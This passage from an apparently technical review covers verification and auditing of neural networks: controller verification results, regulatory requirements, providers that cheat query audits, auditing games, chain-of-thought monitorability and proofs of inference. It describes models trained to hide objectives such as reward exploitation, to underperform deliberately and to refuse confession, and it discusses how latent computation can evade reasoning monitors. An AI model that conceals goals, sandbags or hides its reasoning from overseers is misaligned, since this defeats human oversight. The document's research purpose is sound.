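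Other problems took longer. The table shows results for several kinds of controller, with the times in seconds.

| Problem | Controller network | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a safe distance from a car | Five layers of 20 neurons | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Steering a simple car to a target | One hidden layer of 500 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | Two hidden layers of 64 | 412 | 135 | Not verified |
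| Avoiding an obstacle, robust training | Two hidden layers of 64 | 2.3 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
| Stabilizing a four-rotor drone | Three hidden layers of 64 | 33 | 3,466 | Not verified |

The car-following controller took less time to verify than the one with a single hidden layer, but the two perform different tasks and have different numbers of neurons. The obstacle-avoidance rows are a fairer comparison because they share the same task and network shape. Training the controller on ranges of inputs instead of single points made verification about 180 times faster with CORA and 6 times faster with CROWN-Reach. This agrees with the earlier experiments, in which training affected verification more than shape did.

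Closed-loop verification also has difficulties that do not come from the network. One controller balances a pole by acting every 0.02 seconds, so a proof covering ten seconds must follow 500 decisions, and small errors in the bounds can build up. CORA verified this controller only for a smaller set of starting positions. No tool verified a spacecraft-docking controller with two hidden layers. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the complicated safety rule the controller must satisfy. None of the controllers in the competition has more than five hidden layers or a thousand neurons, so the results provide little evidence about deeper ones.

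### What authorities ask for

In 2018, Julian and colleagues described the use of neural networks in safety-critical certified avionics as unprecedented. The industry has since proposed the kinds of evidence that might support certification. One VNN-COMP problem comes from the aerospace company Collins, whose networks predict how much longer a mechanical part will last. Kaulen and colleagues list three kinds of property to prove about them:

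- Robustness: the prediction changes little when some sensor readings vary by 5% to 40%.
- Monotonicity: the prediction moves in the expected direction when certain readings rise or fall.
- If-then rules: readings within given ranges lead to a prediction within an expected range.

The three convolutional networks differ in number of filters and input size. The properties concern only how the predictions respond to the readings, so a larger network that satisfied them would be as acceptable as a smaller one.

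The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) takes a similar approach in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning. EASA asks developers to show how they managed their data, how they trained the model, and how well the model performs on new inputs and when inputs vary. It also asks for explanations suited to the people who need them, such as engineers or pilots. Developers must describe the model's architecture, but the paper sets no maximum number of layers, neurons or parameters. EASA treats formal methods as one possible way to produce evidence, and it examined them with Collins in a 2023 study that used the same part-lifetime problem.

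The EU AI Act applies to aircraft mostly indirectly, by requiring lawmakers to take its standards into account when they write aviation rules. For other high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness, developers must document the system's general logic, main design choices, data, testing and limitations. The system must also be transparent enough for the organization using it to interpret its output and use that output appropriately. The law does not require a network's individual parts to be readable and sets no limit on depth, width or parameter count.

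The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment effective July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses that the law lists, such as credit and hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules.

The AI Act considers model size in one context, its rules for general-purpose models such as large language models. Since August 2025, developers of these models have generally had to document the architecture and number of parameters. The European Commission can also consider the parameter count, among other factors, when deciding whether such a model poses a "systemic risk". These rules treat size as a sign of what a model can do, not of how hard it is to understand.

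## Audits of deployed models

Since the law sets no limit on depth, an auditor usually has to examine a deployed model as its provider built it. An auditor who can only send queries cannot tell a deep network from a shallow one that computes the same function. In that case, depth can matter only indirectly, by affecting which functions the provider could be using.

### When the provider can change the model

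Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, studied providers that try to cheat audits. The provider tells the auditor what class of models it uses, such as decision trees up to a certain depth, and the auditor sends queries. After the audit, the provider can switch to any other model in the class that gives the same answers to those queries, so repeating them would not reveal the change.

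Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants, 300 women and 700 men. An auditor measures the approval rate among women minus the rate among men, which can range from −1 to 1. She queries 30 of the women and 70 of the men. If the lender's model class contains every possible function, the lender can keep those 100 answers while approving all the other women and refusing all the other men, or the reverse. The gap can therefore lie anywhere in a range 1.8 wide. Godinot and colleagues prove that, with such a class, the width is always 2 minus the sum of the shares queried in each group, so random sampling is as good as any other way of choosing applicants.

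A more limited class gives the auditor a better guarantee. Suppose the lender can use only a list of approved applicants with a fixed maximum length, and the list has room for 50 more names after the audit. The lender can add 50 women or 50 men, so the gap can vary by at most 50/300 + 50/700, or about 0.24.

For more realistic models, Godinot and colleagues measured capacity by how well a class can fit random labels. The score runs from 0, for a class that does no better than chance, to 1, for a class that can fit any labels. They compared capacity with manipulability, the average width of the range after a random audit. They tested 500 combinations of model type and settings, using datasets of students' exam results, defendants' reoffending and adults' incomes. The auditor queried 10% of each dataset.

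Manipulability rose with capacity on all three datasets and came close to its maximum of 2 on the student and income data. Decision trees could reach the maximum, so models that people consider readable can still be hard to audit by queries. On the two larger datasets, the settings that predicted new cases best had manipulability near zero, so an honest provider would probably be easy to audit. But a dishonest provider could usually choose the most manipulable settings and lose less than one percentage point of accuracy.

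The experiments included linear models, perceptrons and two kinds of tree-based model, but did not vary neural network depth. Some consequences for depth follow from the definitions alone. "Any network with eight hidden neurons" is a broader class than "any network with one layer of eight hidden neurons", so allowing the broader class can only weaken the auditor's guarantee or leave it unchanged. A promise to use one hidden layer gives the auditor little assurance without a limit on width, since a wide enough layer can fit any labels on a finite set of applicants.

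### Finding planted flaws with queries

Auditors can learn a great deal by querying a model if the provider does not change it. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models to predict how patients would fare after a stroke, then made 24 copies with one planted flaw each. Each copy underestimated the risk for some group of patients, reversed the effect of a known risk factor, or changed its prediction abruptly at an arbitrary cutoff.

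GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, audited each model three times by writing code to query it. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs and listed it first in 68 of them. A script that Liu and Yang wrote for the purpose found all 24 flaws, but they already knew what kinds to look for. Their instructions to Astra also named the kinds of problem, and the flaws were large. For example, the planted underestimates would lower a predicted risk of 50% to 27%. The results therefore don't show how often Astra would find a subtle or unexpected flaw.

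Astra also reported many less serious problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed a test that Liu and Yang had set in advance. Most of the failures described real but small effects, while 15% of all the checkable reports matched nothing in the model.

For two of the neural networks without planted flaws, Liu and Yang also gave Astra the weights. The surrogates it wrote with them accounted for 95.1% of the variation in the networks' outputs, compared with 94.7% when it could only query the networks. These networks had 25 inputs and one or two hidden layers of at most 32 neurons, so weights might be more useful for a larger network. The comparison did not test whether the weights helped Astra find flaws.

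### What access to the weights adds

A language model accepts so many different inputs that an auditor may never try the ones that trigger a hidden behavior. Researchers study this problem with auditing games, in which they train a behavior into a model and ask others to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two games from 2025. In one, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward signal and to conceal this objective. They gave four teams different levels of access, and three found the objective. In the other, Taylor and colleagues found that queries alone were not enough to identify models trained to deliberately underperform on tests.

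Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger set of 56 models, all versions of Llama 3.3 70B, with 14 hidden behaviors among them, such as flattering users or favoring one country's interests. Half the models learned their behavior from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, either by having it imitate answers that reveal nothing or by a stricter method that also penalized confessions.

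An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. With ordinary chat alone, one of its guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. White-box tools, which read or alter a model's internal values, had mixed effects.

| Source of the behavior | Training against confession | Average effect of white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
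| Conversations | Imitation | Little change, at about 34% |
| Documents | With penalties | Success fell by 3.5 points |
| Conversations | With penalties | Success fell by 3.8 points |

The best tools had a second language model write many varied prompts and collected the audited model's responses, without using its weights. In the most successful version, the audited model continued raw text outside the usual chat format, and the agent succeeded in 58.0% of runs. This still requires more access than a public chat window provides.

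Internal evidence helped in some cases. In one group of models, the agent found a bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a layer's values into more readable features. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two tools that only generated prompts. In another case, the sparse autoencoder revealed features related to programming tests, but the agent did not connect them to the hidden behavior of writing code that passes only the given tests.

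When Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent to audit the models, its success rate, averaged over all the tools, ranged from 22.2% to 51.3% depending on how the models had been trained. Neither depth nor size can explain this range, because all the models have the same number of layers and parameters. Human experts might make better use of the internal evidence than the agent did. The researchers also warn that behaviors added by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that emerge gradually.

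Other experiments give stronger support for giving auditors access to the weights. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes a model trained to act on a user's gender without revealing that it had this information. When the user asked directly, the model did not disclose the gender, but its internal values still contained a strong signal for "female". *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) measures bias by changing a model's internal values and observing the effect on its predictions. The method often indicated substantial bias where ordinary tests of inputs and outputs had found little. A different way of varying the inputs then confirmed the bias.

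That last result suggests how access to a model's weights can help an auditor, even though the right input would reveal any harmful answer without them. The auditor can use evidence from inside the model to choose which inputs to try. However, theory shows that some planted flaws can escape inspection even in shallow networks.

### Computation between written words

Many language models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An auditor can read this text without tracing any weights. The text is more likely to contain the important steps if the model can do little computation between written tokens.

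Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a measure called opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain of basic operations between two points that people can read. It counts operations that must happen one after another, so it differs from the number of hidden layers. A basic operation combines two numbers, such as by adding them, or applies a function such as ReLU to one number. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because a program can add two pairs at the same time and then add the results. Adding n numbers takes about log₂ n steps.

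Their example is a ReLU network with one input, one output and two hidden layers of four neurons, without biases:

1. The first hidden layer multiplies the input by its weights and applies ReLU, which takes 2 steps.
2. The second multiplies, adds four numbers and applies ReLU, which takes 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 steps.
3. The output multiplies and adds four numbers, which takes 1 + 2 = 3 steps.

The total of 9 is an upper limit. The formal definition takes the shortest chain among all reasonably small circuits that compute the same function, and it counts any piecewise smooth function of one number as a single operation. Strictly, this network and every version of the ten-fold zigzag therefore have a serial depth of 1. The measure depends on the function rather than the arrangement of layers, at least among circuits within the size limit. Finding the true minimum for a large network is probably infeasible,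 so researchers report upper limits based on its actual layers.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated these limits for Google's Gemma 3 models, treating every token as readable.

| Model | Parameters | Upper limit on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 1 billion | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 billion | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 billion | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 11,662 |

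The largest model has 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the serial depth. An automatic calculator, which gives somewhat higher limits, put Gemma 3 12B at 11,268 but a 28-layer model with 91 billion parameters, about 11 billion of them active for each token, at only 4,096. A model can therefore be very large and still do relatively little computation in sequence.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

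depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is the length of the list of numbers representing each token, and S is the number of tokens in the text. Both logarithms are rounded up. For 100 layers, d = 8,192 and S = 131,072, the serial depth is 100 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 8,600. Doubling d and using only 25 layers gives a network with about as many parameters but a serial depth of 2,250. If two transformers are the same size, the shallower one therefore has to write out its reasoning more often when a task requires a long sequence of steps.

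Both measures depend on what counts as readable. Sheffield and colleagues count a token as readable if the model first learned its meaning from ordinary text, code or other material that people understand, even if later training makes the written reasoning garbled. This lets a developer calculate the depth before training begins, but an auditor can't conclude from a low number that the reasoning is clear or honest. Readable text also records only part of the computation that produced it.

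### Small models that run in a loop

A looped transformer runs its activations through the same layers several times before producing the next token. Two passes through 60 layers give about the same serial depth as one pass through 120 layers, with roughly half the parameters. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which a shallow looped transformer nearly matched an ordinary one of the same total depth on arithmetic and reasoning tasks.

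A model with 60 layers, d = 8,192 and S = 131,072 has a serial depth of 5,160 by the approximate formula. Twenty passes through the same layers would raise this to 103,200 without adding parameters. Sheffield and colleagues report that no openly available model with a written chain of thought exceeds 17,000. The depth grows further if the first pass for a new token can read results from the last pass for earlier tokens, because the hidden chain then lengthens with every token.

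Looping might already affect a deployed model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Sheffield and colleagues note that Astra's reasoning is much harder to monitor than that of OpenAI's earlier models, and that some reports suggest Astra is looped. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues consider it possible that Astra is two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors, but it is unclear why its reasoning is harder to monitor.

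An auditor has fewer weights to examine in a looped model, which runs the same layers repeatedly, but each weight may have a different effect on each pass. For example, a layer that performs one fold would produce a zigzag with 1,023 bends if run ten times, using the same few weights on every pass.

In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for step-by-step reasoning inside Huginn-3.5B, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters. They converted its internal values into predicted tokens after different amounts of computation and tracked how highly the intermediate and final results ranked. If the model solved (2 + 3) × 4 step by step, 5 should rank highly first and 20 later. They found only limited evidence of such a sequence. How readable the values were also depended heavily on the layer and the conversion method.

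These results could mean either that Huginn does not reason in such steps or that the methods failed to detect them. Extra passes improved its performance only slightly, which fits the first explanation. A model that gained more from extra passes might have clearer steps, or it might just have more hidden computation to decode.

*Inside the Loop* (2026) studies looped transformers on the task of following a permutation from one item to the next, and *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) examines how the same weights can do different work on different passes. Also in 2026, Google DeepMind researchers studied DiffusionGemma, which revises text repeatedly instead of looping its layers but, like looped transformers, carries unreadable values from one step to the next. Sheffield and colleagues report that the researchers could often work out what those values represented, but doubt that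 such methods can fully replace a readable chain of thought and expect them to become less effective as models grow.

### Proving which model answered

An audit is of little use if the provider later serves a different model, but cryptography offers a way to detect the switch. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. With each answer, it then supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that those weights produced the answer and discloses nothing else about them. The dishonest lender in the earlier example could no longer switch models unnoticed. The proof would not show that the committed model was fair, so the auditor would still have to test it.

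The provider has to prove that it ran the model correctly, which takes far longer than running the model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a system for such proofs, took 388 seconds to produce a proof for Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. Checking the proof took 2.4 seconds. *DiFR* (2025) reports that proving one run of the 13-billion-parameter version takes 803 seconds. A model runs once for each token it writes, so proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days.

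An ordinary feedforward network uses each weight once per input, so a proof for a more compact network covers fewer operations. A proof for the ten-layer zigzag would cover roughly one-fiftieth as many as a proof for the one-layer version.

In transformers, parameter count is a less reliable guide to proving time. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which concerns proofs about how a provider trained a model, reports that increasing the parameter count 104-fold increased proving time only 8.3-fold, from 15.7 to 130.6 seconds. For models with somewhat over a billion parameters, softmax, the step that turns attention scores into weights, took more than half the proving time. Softmax has no parameters of its own, and its workload depends on the number of attention heads and the length of the text.

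Proving that a deep network was run correctly need not take longer than proving it for a shallow one with the same number of operations. *NanoZK* (2026) makes a separate proof for each layer and links the proofs by checking that each layer starts with the values the previous one produced. With enough computers, the provider can prove all the layers at once, so the wait depends on the slowest layer. The total work still grows with the number of layers.

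Providers can also prove only part of a computation, which gives weaker assurance than proving every operation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the provider commits to all the values in a run but reveals only those along one path through the network. Making the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and checking the proof took about 12. The proof was 3.4 megabytes, much larger than zkLLM's 183 kilobytes.

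Looping removes much of the advantage of having few parameters. If a 60-layer transformer runs its layers 20 times for each token, the provider can store and commit to only 60 layers of weights, but a full proof must cover the operations of 1,200 layers.
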